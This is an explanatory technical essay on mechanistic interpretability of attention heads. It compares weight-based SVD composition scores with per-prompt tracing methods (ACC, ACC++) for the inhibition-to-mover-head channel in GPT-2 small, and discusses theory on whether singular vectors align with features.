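The SVD splits the QK matrix of 9.9 into 64 components, each with a query direction *q*, a key direction *k* and a strength *s*. If *x* is the stream at "to" and *y* is the stream at "Mary", the attention score before the division by 8 is

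```
score = sum over the 64 components of  s × (x · qᵀ) × (k · yᵀ)
```

A component adds a lot to the score only if the stream at "to" lies partly along its query direction and the stream at "Mary" lies partly along its key direction. The directions are fixed, but the 64 terms change with every prompt, and some are negative.

Franco and Crovella found that a few large positive terms usually make up nearly all of the score, while the rest roughly cancel. To separate the two groups, they discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. For example, if the terms are 12, 7, 2, 1, −1 and −4, the score is 17. The four smallest terms add up to −2, and including the 7 would make the sum positive, so only the 12 and the 7 remain. In GPT-2 small, this typically leaves 20 components or fewer, and often two or three.

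They applied this to 256 names sentences, looking only at cases where a head gave more than half its attention to a single earlier token. These are the components that remained for four of the heads:

| Head | Role | Components that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | Inhibition head | About six, largely the same ones each time |
| 9.9 | Mover head | A larger set, 12 of which recur in at least 100 cases |
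| 3.0 | Duplicate token head | A broad range |
| 4.11 | Previous token head | Mainly one |

These figures describe how each head decides where to attend, which can take far more or far fewer directions than its output does. Head 4.11 needs only one direction to find the previous token, but Merullo and colleagues found that no single component stood out in what it passes to induction head 5.5. Head 3.0, by contrast, needs many directions to check that two tokens are the same, but its signal to the inhibition heads uses at most two.

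For the same reason, the 12 recurring components of head 9.9 are consistent with the finding that each inhibition head has one dominant component. The 12 include everything that regularly makes head 9.9 attend to the right word, not just the inhibition signal. For instance, their key directions separate names from other words, which a mover head would need to do even if no name were repeated.

A small, consistent set of components of a head's QK matrix accounts for most of its score whether or not the head is attending mainly to one token, but the set is completely different in the two cases. So the heads don't simply rely on the strongest components.

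### Finding the heads that wrote the signal

The next step is to find out where the relevant part of the query came from. If an earlier head wrote the vector *o* at "to", Franco and Crovella estimate its contribution as

```
contribution = sum over the remaining components of  √s × (o · qᵀ)
```

The square root splits each component's strength equally between the query side and the key side. The method also adjusts for layer normalization. The formula is still an approximation because it leaves out how well "Mary" matches each key direction. The exact contribution of one component is *s* × (*o* · *q*ᵀ) × (*k* · *y*ᵀ).

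When Franco and Crovella used all 64 components, many heads in the middle layers appeared to contribute to the mover heads, and the known inhibition heads didn't stand out. After they discarded the cancelling components, head 8.6 stood out as a writer to both 9.9 and 10.0, and 7.3 and 7.9 stood out as writers to 9.9.

They then repeated the procedure on the heads they had found, working back towards layer 0. At each step they followed the smallest set of heads that supplied at least 70% of the total contribution. When they kept only the connections that appeared more than 170 times in the 256 sentences, 21 heads remained. Of these, 11 belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, which gives a precision of 0.52. Only 16 of the circuit's 26 heads could appear in a trace that starts from the mover heads, so the recall is 11 out of 16, or 0.69.

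These figures slightly overstate how well the trace recovers the circuit, since it starts from three heads already known to be in it. If all three are among the 11, the trace found 8 of the other 13 circuit heads, along with 10 heads that aren't in the circuit.

However, some of the extra heads may be real parts of the mechanism that earlier work missed. For example, head 2.8 attends to the verb ("gave") and writes to both previous token head 4.11 and inhibition head 8.6. Removing what head 2.8 writes to later heads affected the model's answers.

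### Removing and boosting the signal

To test the connections, Franco and Crovella projected the earlier head's output onto the directions that the later head was using. They either subtracted this projection (ablation) or added it a second time (boosting). They did this in two places:

- In a *global* intervention, they changed the earlier head's output, so every later part of the model could be affected.
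- In a *local* intervention, they changed only what one later head reads.

As a control, they used the same number of directions chosen at random from the later head's other components.

Ablating almost any of the tested connections reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and boosting one generally increased it. Connections with larger estimated contributions generally had larger effects. These interventions changed the residual stream very little locally. In most cases, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after was above 0.999.

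Ablation lowers the later head's attention, as expected, because Franco and Crovella chose these directions for their contribution to it. The effect on the answer is better evidence, since the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

Mover head 9.6 is an exception. Local ablation lowered its attention to the correct name, as expected, but raised the model's preference for that name. Boosting had the opposite effect. Global ablation reduced the preference, as usual.

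Franco and Crovella suggest that head 9.6 plays a different role from the other two mover heads. Later heads might also be overcompensating for the change, since Wang and colleagues found that other heads readily take over the copying. Either way, a mover head's attention, and therefore the inhibition score, can poorly predict the model's answer.

### Comparing the attended word with the alternatives

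The 2024 method has a serious weakness in detecting inhibition. It decomposes only the score of the word that the mover head attends to, but attention depends on how that score compares with the others. If an inhibition head lowered the score for "John" and left the score for "Mary" unchanged, it would shift attention toward "Mary", yet the method would attribute none of that shift to the head. The method would also attribute an effect to a head that raised every word's score equally, even though this would leave the attention unchanged.

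*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced a second version, called *attention-causal communication* (ACC), that deals with this problem. The poster for the same work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes the goal as a counterfactual. The goal is to find the smallest set of earlier parts of the model, and the smallest set of directions, such that the head wouldn't have attended to the word if those parts hadn't written along those directions.

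Softmax makes this hard to calculate because it is nonlinear, so ACC replaces it with a simpler quantity called *relative attention*:

```
relative attention = score of the attended word − average score of the other words
```

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so one can still divide it among components and heads. An inhibition head now gets credit for lowering the score for "John", and a head that raises every score equally gets none. Any word that receives more than an equal share of the attention has positive relative attention.

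The converse doesn't hold, and relative attention can give credit to signals that make no difference. Suppose a mover head can attend to "Mary", "John" or "went", with scores of 3, 3 and −5 after the division by 8. Lowering the score for "John" by 4 has a very different effect from lowering the score for "went" by 4:

| Change | Attention to "Mary" | Relative attention of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4 |
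| "John" lowered by 4 | 98% | 6 |
| "went" lowered by 4 | 50% | 6 |

"went" was already getting almost no attention, so lowering its score further has almost no effect. Relative attention gives every alternative the same weight, so the two changes count equally.

ACC first finds a small set of directions that accounts for the relative attention, and then a small set of earlier parts of the model that write along those directions. Because it chooses the two sets separately, if it selects five directions and ten heads, the result doesn't show which of the 50 combinations matter.

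(One useful by-product was the discovery of signals that make heads place their attention on the first token when they have nothing better to attend to. The 2024 version had left such cases out.)

### Removing signals until the attention disappears

Franco and colleagues addressed both problems in the third version, ACC++. For 9.9 attending from "to" to "Mary", it works like this:

1. Collect everything that earlier parts of the model wrote at "to". For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, this means the starting vector and the outputs of 108 attention heads and 9 MLPs.
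2. Split each of these 118 vectors along the 64 query directions of 9.9. This gives 7,552 candidate signals, each of which pairs one writer with one direction.
3. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the score of every word that 9.9 could attend to, and rank the candidates by their effect on the attention to "Mary".
4. Remove the highest-ranked candidate, recalculate the attention using the real softmax, and repeat until the attention to "Mary" falls below a threshold.

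The removed candidates are the explanation. A similar search on the key side finds the signals at the earlier words, but it removes each candidate from all of those words at once. To build a whole circuit, Franco and colleagues start from the parts of the model that directly affect the answer and repeat the search on each head they find.

The ranking in step 3 uses *integrated gradients*, a general method for dividing up the output of a nonlinear function among its inputs. Imagine scaling all of the scores up together from zero, where every word gets equal attention, to their actual values. At each point along the way, a candidate earns credit in proportion to

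```
attention to "Mary" × (what it adds to "Mary" − what it adds to the average word)
```

The average weights each word by its attention at that point. A candidate's total credit is its average along the whole path. A candidate that adds the same amount to every word still gets no credit, but changes to words that get little attention now count for less. If two separate signals produced the two changes in the example above, the one that lowers "John" would get about five times as much credit as the one that lowers "went", whereas relative attention would give them equal credit.

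The threshold for the names task is 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens, or about 0.16 for a 16-token prompt. The mover heads give "Mary" an average attention of 0.59, so the search can stop well before the attention reaches zero. The search finds a set of signals without which head 9.9 would mostly stop attending to "Mary", but it may miss weaker signals that also contribute.

Franco and colleagues chose the threshold by looking for a bend in the distribution of attention values, and they concede that they have no principled rule for setting it. A lower threshold produces a larger circuit. They also rank the candidates only once, before removing any, so the set may not be the smallest possible.

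The circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. These are the average numbers of connections per names prompt:

| Model | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160m | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

Franco and colleagues argue that many of the connections in the larger circuits were spurious, because they aren't needed to explain the attention. But part of the reduction probably comes from the stopping rule, since ACC adds contributions until they account for all of the relative attention, while ACC++ stops once the attention is below the threshold. The smaller circuits overlap with the previously known ones about as well as the ACC circuits do, which is more reassuring because it suggests that the reduction didn't come mainly from dropping known heads.

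### The problem with rotary position embeddings

Merullo and colleagues could not properly calculate query-side scores for models with rotary position embeddings, such as Pythia-160m. They attribute this to nonlinearities between the query and the key. For any given pair of positions, however, the rotation is linear. The difficulty is that it changes with the distance between the two tokens:

```
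score = x · W_Q · R(distance) · W_Kᵀ · yᵀ
```

*W_Q* and *W_K* are the query and key matrices, and *R* is the rotation. Each distance therefore has its own QK matrix.

A two-dimensional example shows why this matters. Suppose the query and key point in the same direction before the rotation, and each step between the tokens rotates one relative to the other by 30 degrees. If both have length one, their dot product is 1 at a distance of zero, 0 at a distance of three and −1 at a distance of six. The same signal from an earlier head could raise a word's attention score at one distance and lower it at another. (Real models rotate many pairs of dimensions at different speeds, so the overall effect is less simple.)

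ACC used a separate matrix for each position. In ACC++, Franco and colleagues instead apply the rotation to the stream vectors:

1. Calculate the query from the stream at "to" as usual, and rotate it according to its position.
2. Find a stream vector that would have produced this rotated query without any rotation. The pseudoinverse of *W_Q*, a matrix that undoes *W_Q* within the 64 dimensions of the query, gives such a vector.
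3. Do the same for the key at each earlier token.

The attention score is then *x′* · QK · *y′*ᵀ, where *x′* and *y′* are the adjusted stream vectors. QK is the same at every position, so one SVD per head is enough. The procedure requires that neither *W_Q* nor *W_K* collapses any of the 64 dimensions, even approximately, and Franco and colleagues checked this for the models they studied.

ACC++ treats biases in a similar way. GPT-2 small adds a fixed vector to each query and key, and ACC++ represents that fixed vector by adding to the residual stream a vector that would have produced it. The 2024 version instead appended an extra coordinate, always equal to 1, to each stream vector.

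This doesn't make the weight-only score work, because the rotation still depends on the tokens' positions. One can calculate the adjusted vectors for a particular prompt, but not from the weights alone. To score component 6.6.2 of Pythia-160m against mover head 9.5, one would still have to choose a distance between tokens or average over many distances. Merullo and colleagues suggest scoring the query and key matrices separately, but did not try this.

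In GPT-2 small, a query direction of 9.9 is the same residual stream direction at every position. In Pythia-160m and Gemma-2 2B, a single direction in the adjusted vectors can correspond to a different residual stream direction at each position. If a signal in one of these models uses only one adjusted direction, it still lies along one stream direction at any given position, but that direction might change between positions, unlike that of the output of 8.10.1.

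### Do the two approaches find the same heads?

Both approaches identify 7.9 and 8.6 as heads that influence 9.9. They differ on some of the others:

| Head | Match between its best component and 9.9 | Effect of deleting that component on the inhibition score | Tracing back from 9.9 (2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | Stands out within the head | Little | Stands out |
| 7.9 | Stands out within the head | Clear drop | Stands out |
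| 8.6 | Stands out within the head | Clear drop | Stands out most |
| 8.10 | Stands out within the head | Clear drop | Not singled out |
| 8.3 | Highest in the model | Almost none | Not singled out |

Deleting the best component of head 7.3 had little effect. One possible explanation is that the head as a whole writes too little on names sentences, but the tracing result for 7.3 makes this less likely. The head might instead spread its signal over several components.

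Conversely, head 9.9 clearly responds to 8.10, as Merullo and colleagues showed by scaling 8.10.1, but Franco and Crovella don't list 8.10 among the heads that stood out after filtering, or among the inhibition heads in the network of alternative paths they describe.

The blind spot in the 2024 version could be responsible. If 8.10 works mainly by lowering the score for "John", rather than by raising the score for "Mary", that version would underestimate it. ACC++ should not have this problem. Counting how often 8.10 appears among the signals ACC++ finds for 9.9 on the same sentences would therefore be a good test.

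A per-prompt method would correctly leave out head 8.3, which hardly matters for names sentences despite its high score. But tracing only names sentences would not reveal that 8.3 might influence 9.9 on other kinds of text.

Franco and Crovella make two criticisms of the weight-based approach. Merullo and colleagues chose one or two components by hand in each case, and a score based only on weights can't account for different inputs using different components. Both points are fair, but tracing also involves manual choices, including the 50% rule for attention, the 70% rule for contributions and the threshold in ACC++. Tracing also requires running the model on every prompt, whereas the weights need scoring only once.

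The two approaches also divide up the same message differently. Component 8.6.2 writes along one direction in the stream. If that direction overlaps with several of 9.9's query directions, ACC++ would treat a single message as several candidate signals. Several inhibition components could also write along the same query direction of 9.9. Projecting the output directions of 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 onto the 64 query directions of 9.9 would measure these overlaps. This would be easy and would show much more directly whether the two approaches have found the same channel.

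### What tracing through attention leaves out

All three versions explain why a head attends where it does, so they follow queries and keys but not values. This is a significant gap in the names task because inhibition head 8.6 gets the information about which name to avoid through its values, from duplicate token head 3.0 and the induction heads. Tracing finds these heads only if they also help direct 8.6's attention to the second "John". The composition score doesn't have this gap because it has a version for values.

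ACC++ also doesn't trace what causes an MLP to write a signal, though it can show that the signal affected a later head's attention. For example, Gemma-2 2B correctly completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Franco and colleagues traced this to head 18.5, which attends from "is" to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the sentence. An MLP in layer 17 writes the signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to a related place. The circuit doesn't show how that MLP computes that a place is needed, which is arguably one of the more interesting steps.

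Researchers at Anthropic had the opposite problem with *attribution graphs*, which represent a single run of a model as a network of causes. They could break down what MLPs do, but had no equivalent method for attention until *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., 2025) introduced one.

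## Whether singular vectors are the right directions to look for

The SVD returns orthogonal directions in order of strength, even if a head's signals aren't arranged that way. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives reasons to expect singular vectors to roughly match features in the QK matrices, which determine where heads attend. Its theory doesn't cover the OV matrices, where Merullo and colleagues found the inhibition channels, so the evidence for those channels still comes mostly from interventions.

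### When two signals overlap

An OV matrix of rank 64 can be written as a sum of 64 rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, all of which give the same head output. The SVD gives the one whose input directions are orthogonal to each other and whose output directions are too, but nothing in training requires a head's signals to be orthogonal in this way.

Suppose a head sends two signals. When it reads (1, 0) it writes (1, 0), and when it reads (0, 1) it writes (0.6, 0.8). The two outputs are about 53 degrees apart. The SVD of the head's matrix gives:

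| Component | Strength | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| 1 | 0.63 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.45, −0.89) |

Component 0 writes halfway between the two signals, and component 1 writes along their difference. Deleting component 0 would weaken both signals, so an experimenter could easily conclude that the head sends only one.

### One head and one pair of features

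In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions, called *features*, the model uses to represent things like "this is a name". Franco and colleagues therefore built a toy model in which they could see the features directly and compare them with the singular vectors.

The toy model has 20 features, each a direction in a space with only 10 dimensions. Each token is the sum of a random selection of features with random strengths. The model learns the feature directions while learning to identify which features are in each token and to attend to the right tokens with its one attention head.

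Without the attention head, the features settled into 10 pairs of opposite directions. Franco and colleagues then trained the head to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. The head's QK matrix developed a single large singular value, whose query direction lined up with the first feature and whose key direction lined up with the second. Both features also became orthogonal to the other 18, which shared the remaining eight dimensions.

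The theorem behind this concerns a head that looks for one query feature *x*₁ and one key feature *y*₁. After training, its QK matrix has rank one, and its query direction is proportional to

```
x₁ · C⁻¹,   where   C = sum over all query-side features of xᵢᵀ · xᵢ
```

The key direction has the same form. *C* is what Franco and colleagues call the covariance of the features. It describes how the features' directions overlap, and has nothing to do with how often two features occur together. (In the theorem, every feature appears independently of the others.)

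With just two features, *x*₁ = (1, 0) and *x*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the calculation is:

```
C = [ 1.36  0.48 ]      x₁ · C⁻¹ = (1, −0.75)
    [ 0.48  0.64 ]
```

Scaled to length one, the query direction is (0.8, −0.6). It is 37 degrees away from *x*₁, the feature the head detects, and at right angles to *x*₂. The tilt is useful because a head that read along *x*₁ itself would respond with 0.6 to a token that contained only *x*₂. The tilted direction gives 0.8 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂.

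Multiplying (1, −0.75) by *C* gives back (1, 0), so we can undo the tilt if we know *C*. But calculating *C* requires a full list of the features, which is what we were hoping to find.

The tilt disappears if the features are evenly spread, because *C* is then a multiple of the identity matrix and multiplying by *C*'s inverse only changes a vector's length. For the 10 opposite pairs, for example, *C* is twice the identity. The tilt also disappears for any feature at right angles to all the others.

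The formal version of the theorem covers only a head trained to match a target head that already has rank one and the tilted directions. The proof shows that this target is the unique optimum of training. The target is a sensible choice because it is the best least-squares fit to the rule "score 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise". But when features outnumber dimensions, a head generally can't fit that rule exactly, and the theorem doesn't cover training on the rule itself.

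### Many pairs and uneven features

Signals could still overlap in a head that uses several feature pairs. Franco and colleagues trained a larger toy model, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, whose head had to detect 20 pairs at once. The target score was 26 for the most important pair and fell in steps of one to 7 for the least important. All 40 features lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target scores.

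They explain this by saying that the singular vectors and the features both move. In a smaller run with four pairs, the strongest query direction reached its final position at around step 1,500. The second direction kept moving until about step 4,000, and then the second feature abruptly shifted to a right angle with the first. The features move apart because overlap makes it harder to work out what went into a token.

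This is the part I least expect to carry over to a real model. The toy model's features only need to be arranged for one head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a feature that many of them read can't easily become orthogonal to everything else each of them reads. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one head.

Features in GPT-2 small also seem to be far from evenly spread. Franco and colleagues estimated this using directions from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break activations down into candidate features. In the most crowded direction, the features' combined squared length was 11 to 56 times what it would be if they were evenly spread, depending on the layer. They also proved that singular vectors stay close to the features when the unevenness is small. If both sides are equally uneven, this guarantee holds only up to a factor of about 1.1.

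They therefore tested this by fixing the toy model's features in place, stretching them along a random direction by amounts in the range measured for GPT-2, and training only the head. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. This is less impressive than it looks, because in 10 dimensions even a random direction has a similarity of about 0.61 with the closest of 10 singular vectors. Undoing the tilt with *C* improved the match considerably, which is good evidence that the theorem's form for the tilt is correct.

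Two further toy experiments bear on real heads:

- With rotary position embeddings, features still lined up with the singular vectors of the plain, unrotated QK matrix. The model put features whose effect didn't depend on distance into the dimensions that rotate slowly. This suggests that plain QK matrices are more informative for models like Pythia-160m than one might fear.
- When a head had more feature pairs to look for than it had dimensions, the least important pairs all shared the weakest component. The other components mostly still had one pair each.

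### A test on GPT-2 and Pythia

Since no one can check the features of a real model directly, Franco and colleagues tested whether a few components account for most of a head's relative attention (the attended word's score minus the average score of the others). This should be true if singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present.

The Pythia-160m analysis used one names sentence and 12 head-and-token pairs from a previously identified circuit, including inhibition head 6.6. At the end of training, one to four components were typically enough to add up to the relative attention. In GPT-2 small, a few components were also enough for most heads across 128 names sentences.

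A low count is weak evidence by itself. Some of the 64 terms are negative, so the few largest positive ones can exceed the total. When 64 random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero have a positive sum, the largest three or four usually add up to at least that sum.

The comparison with random directions is more convincing. Franco and colleagues found that the terms became much more concentrated across checkpoints from Pythia's training. This trend disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so the concentration doesn't come just from a few large singular values. The biggest terms often came from some of the weakest components.

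However, the rotated pieces no longer add up to the head's own QK matrix. The comparison is therefore between the real head and an imaginary one with random directions. It shows that training has fitted the head's directions to the text, but not that the SVD splits the matrix better than another method would. Testing that would require comparing the SVD with other ways of splitting the same matrix.

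### Components of nearly equal strength

As *σ-PCA* (2023) explains, the SVD is unique up to sign only if all the strengths differ. If two components are equally strong, rotating their directions together within the plane they span gives another valid SVD. Software returns an arbitrary one of these.

Near-ties are almost as bad. This matrix has strengths of 1.01 and 1, and its singular vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1):

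```
[ 1.01  0    ]
[ 0     1.00 ]
```

Changing the two zeros to 0.01 rotates both singular vectors by 32 degrees. If the strengths were 2 and 1, the same change would rotate them by only 0.6 degrees. In general, the possible rotation depends on the size of the change divided by the gap between the strengths.

This problem does not arise in the cases Franco and colleagues study. Their theorem assumes that only one component has nonzero strength, and their experiments with several pairs always use different target scores for each pair, so neither covers a head that uses two features equally.

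Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which carry the duplicate signal to the inhibition heads, rank next to each other in strength. If their strengths are nearly equal, the plane they span is meaningful but its split into these two directions isn't, so it would be safer to treat them as a pair. It would also be easy to compare the strength of 8.6.2 with those of 8.6.1 and 8.6.3. A clear gap on both sides would mean that small changes in the weights couldn't change the direction of 8.6.2 much.

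### From the reader's matrix to the writer's

The theory is about QK matrices, so it supports tracing back from mover head 9.9 more directly than it supports the search that found the inhibition channels. That search used the singular vectors of the inhibition heads' OV matrices.

The theorem relies on competition between tokens. A head that responds to the wrong feature attends to the wrong token, so training pushes its query and key directions away from features that resemble the right ones. An OV matrix has no such competition built in, and its directions matter only through how later parts of the model use them.

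If an inhibition head sent only one signal, its OV matrix would have rank one and the SVD would return that signal exactly. If it sent several, the SVD would return them all, provided their strengths differed and they were at right angles to each other on both the input and the output side. It is plausible, though not established, that training favours right angles on the output side, because they would make it easier for a later head to read one signal without picking up another.

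The tilt also affects the composition score. Suppose an inhibition head writes along *x*₁ = (1, 0), and the mover head has learned to read along (0.8, −0.6) to filter out *x*₂. The score is then only 0.8, even though the mover head is reading the signal correctly. A component of another head that wrote along (0.8, −0.6) would score 1. So the highest-scoring component may not be the one that carries the signal, and this may also be why 8.3.0 outscores 8.6.2.

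Component 8.10.1 can switch 9.9's attention between the two names even if it is only close to the direction the head uses. A direction 30 degrees off would still deliver 87% of the push, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the alignment is exact. Misalignment could also account for some of what single components leave out, since keeping only the best-matching component would then lose part of the signal.

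### Learning which components matter

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, kept the singular vectors but used training to find which ones a task needs. They split the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into components and gave each component a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its strength. With the model's weights fixed, they trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the originals while making as many masks as possible close to zero. For the OV and MLP matrices, they replaced whatever a mask removed with the corresponding activation from a slightly altered sentence.

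On the names task, dropping 91% of the components lowered accuracy from 79% to 70%. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they counted an answer as correct whenever the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one. The learned selection reproduced the model's predictions much better than keeping the strongest components or a random set did. This agrees with the finding that the inhibition channels aren't the strongest components of their heads.

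Ahmad and colleagues then looked at what individual directions in the mover heads' QK matrices respond to:

| Mover head | Direction | Effect on attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 7th | Raises names (by 3.52 on average) and lowers verbs (by 4.44) |
| 9.6 | 28th | Raises names, often more at the first mention |
| 9.9 | 16th | Scores second mentions 2.31 lower than first mentions |
| 9.9 | 51st | Raises names, especially early ones, and lowers repeats |
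| 10.0 | 6th | Raises names and places |
| 10.0 | 20th | Favours the correct name in 54% to 59% of cases |

(These numbers count from one, and the matrices include the biases, so the 16th direction of 9.9 is not simply the component that would otherwise be called 9.9.15.)

I doubt that the 16th direction of 9.9 is the receiving end of the inhibition channel, as it appears to be, although Ahmad and colleagues compare it to the role of the inhibition heads. The inhibition heads have to make 9.9 score "Mary" higher than the *first* "John", and both are first mentions. Lowering the score of the second "John" is a separate task, and 9.9 could do it without any signal from the inhibition heads, because the second "John" can itself carry the information that it is a repeat.

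The 20th singular direction of head 10.0 comes closer to what the channel has to do, but 54% to 59% is barely above the 50% expected by chance if the alternative is the other name.

An OV component can look important from the weights alone, because it is strong and writes towards the right words, but carry little information about which word to choose. In one task, the model completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The strongest OV component of head 11.7 has a strength of 22.07 and writes towards words like "her" and "herself". But it was about equally active whether the right answer was "he" (0.755) or "she" (0.774), and its mask was almost zero. The strongest component of head 10.9 has less than half the strength, but its activity changed from −0.273 for "he" to 0.652 for "she", and its mask was 1.

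Masks only scale singular vectors, so they can't correct a bad set of directions. In the earlier example with two overlapping signals, no mask can remove one signal and keep the other, because each signal uses both components. Ahmad and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also say that the link between singular directions and the model's actual subroutines has no formal justification. Unlike the component score, their method also needs text from the task.

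### Pieces that need not be at right angles

*Parameter decomposition* replaces the singular vectors with directions learned by training. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) still write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but the pieces can overlap, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix.

The weights can be split in many ways, so a method needs further criteria to choose the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues require the pieces to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed at any one token. Their main test is that removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, even one chosen by an adversary, should leave the model's output almost unchanged. This prevents the method from producing a separate piece for every sentence, because the pieces for other sentences would then interfere with the output.

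They applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained themselves. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token.

In this method, a piece can belong to several heads. The method stacks the query matrices of all the heads in a layer into one large matrix before splitting it, so a query piece reads one direction in the stream and passes the result to every head in that layer, in different amounts. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, every query and key piece involved more than one head. One head in this layer attended mostly to the previous token, and several others did so less strongly. Removing a single query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads.

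Query and key pieces also don't have to come in fixed pairs, unlike the singular vectors in an SVD. One query piece responded to verbs like "is" and "seems" and worked with two key pieces, one that responded to "it" and another that responded mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If a head contained only these pieces, its QK matrix would have rank one, and the SVD would blend the two key pieces into one direction. Blending them wouldn't change the attention scores, but keeping them separate lets us tell which one a given sentence needs.

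This could matter for the inhibition channel, which has several heads on each side. Mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer, as are inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. The SVD treats each head separately, so it would describe a shared signal as several unrelated components. The direction Wu and colleagues trained hints at such sharing, because it worked fairly well on the combined output of the layer 8 heads but not at all on the output of any single head. Parameter decomposition could use a single output piece to represent what 8.6 and 8.10 write. The layer 7 heads would still need separate pieces, because each piece belongs to one weight matrix.

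Bushnaq and colleagues didn't study GPT-2 small or the names task, so this is untested. Their decomposition is also far from exact. When they kept only the pieces marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as it had after a tenth of its training. An adversary searching for the most damaging combination of unneeded pieces changed the model's output moderately with 20 steps and beyond recognition with 160.

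Learning the pieces also involves many choices, including how to weight five training goals. The SVD has no settings, so two people who decompose the same weights will get the same components, apart from signs and ties between singular values.

A less drastic alternative is to estimate how many dimensions a particular signal has. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does this for QK matrices by contrasting activations, and recovers the number of dimensions and the subspaces on the query and key sides. The method works on models with billions of parameters, including Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. It could be applied to head 9.9, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the names, to test whether the position signal is one-dimensional without assuming that it follows any singular vectors.

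## How narrow signalling between layers is

In each inhibition head of GPT-2 small, one direction out of 64 stands out as a match for mover head 9.9. These single directions carry a substantial part of the message, though probably less than half of it. Whether this makes the channel "low-rank" depends on what one counts, and there are at least four candidates:

| What one counts | Inhibition channel in GPT-2 small |
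|---|---|
| The rank of a head's weights | 64 |
| Directions in which one inhibition head writes its message | One stands out in each head |
| Directions along which mover head 9.9 reads | 12 recur often, out of 64 |
| Directions one must keep to preserve the behaviour | More than one per inhibition head |

A small number in one row doesn't imply a small number in another.

### What the weights allow

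The architecture caps the rank of a head's OV and QK matrices at 64, whether or not the model is trained. This is low compared with the residual stream's width of 768, but it is not evidence of what the heads have learned to send.

Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, found that training did not make most of those 64 directions negligible in the QK matrices. In the median head of GPT-2 small, it takes 49 of the 64 components to account for 90% of the matrix's total squared strength. It would take 58 if all the components were equally strong. The strongest component accounts for only 5%.

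The QK matrices therefore use most of the room they have. Lee didn't measure OV matrices, which determine what an inhibition head writes.

### How much one direction per head carries

Deleting a component shows whether the model depends on it, but not how much the component can do alone. Merullo and colleagues ran a more informative test in which they kept only one component in each inhibition head. This left the four heads able to write in four directions in total, instead of up to 256.

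To see what the resulting inhibition scores mean, suppose head 9.9 gives all of its attention to the two names:

| Components kept in each head | Inhibition score | Attention to correct and repeated name | Lead in attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 0.7 | 85% and 15% | 1.73 |
| Best match for 9.9 | 0.3 | 65% and 35% | 0.62 |
| Strongest | 0.04 | 52% and 48% | 0.08 |

The last two columns are illustrative, since the real head also attends to other words. In this simplified case, the best-matching components supply about 36% of the original push towards the correct name, even though they are only four of the 256 directions. The strongest components supply far less.

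The experiment on the strongest components changed only the four inhibition heads, and the inhibition score fell almost to zero. Little of the score therefore seems to come from other parts of the model, and most of the missing 0.4 probably comes from the inhibition heads' other directions.

The single deletions support the same conclusion. Removing the best component of head 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10 lowered the score by 7% to 14%, and removing head 7.3's had little effect. If these drops add up, removing all four components would leave a score of roughly 0.4 to 0.55, so the other 252 directions would contribute at least as much to the score as the best four. The drops may not add up, because softmax is nonlinear, but removing all four together would be an easy way to check.

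Merullo and colleagues report only the two versions with one component per head, so it is unclear how many components are needed to bring the score back to 0.7. Keeping the best two, four or eight in each head would show whether a few directions carry the remainder or whether it is spread over dozens.

Preserving a whole behaviour takes many more directions than sending one message. For the names task, Ahmad and colleagues learned a selection that kept 9% of the components and lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. The QK and OV matrices of GPT-2 small have 18,432 components, and the selection also covered the MLPs, so 9% is more than 1,600 directions. Many of these are presumably used for general tasks, such as recognising that the next word should be a name.

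### How many directions the receiving head uses

Franco and Crovella found that signalling usually involves 20 or fewer of the receiving head's 64 QK components, and often only two or three. They saw a similar pattern in 256 short passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, so the low counts aren't specific to sentences about names.

The low counts alone are weak evidence, since random terms would produce them too. Inhibition head 8.6 provides stronger evidence because it used largely the same six or so components across the 256 names sentences.

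Franco and Crovella acknowledge that their rule may keep too many components. It also leaves out the large negative terms, which they found to be important in determining when a head does *not* attend to something. The number of directions that suppress attention could therefore be different.

ACC++, the version that removes signals until the attention disappears, gives fewer directions per signal. Franco and colleagues report that most of its signals use a single QK direction, and that single-direction signals are the most common kind in every combination of model and task they tried. The models included GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2 2B.

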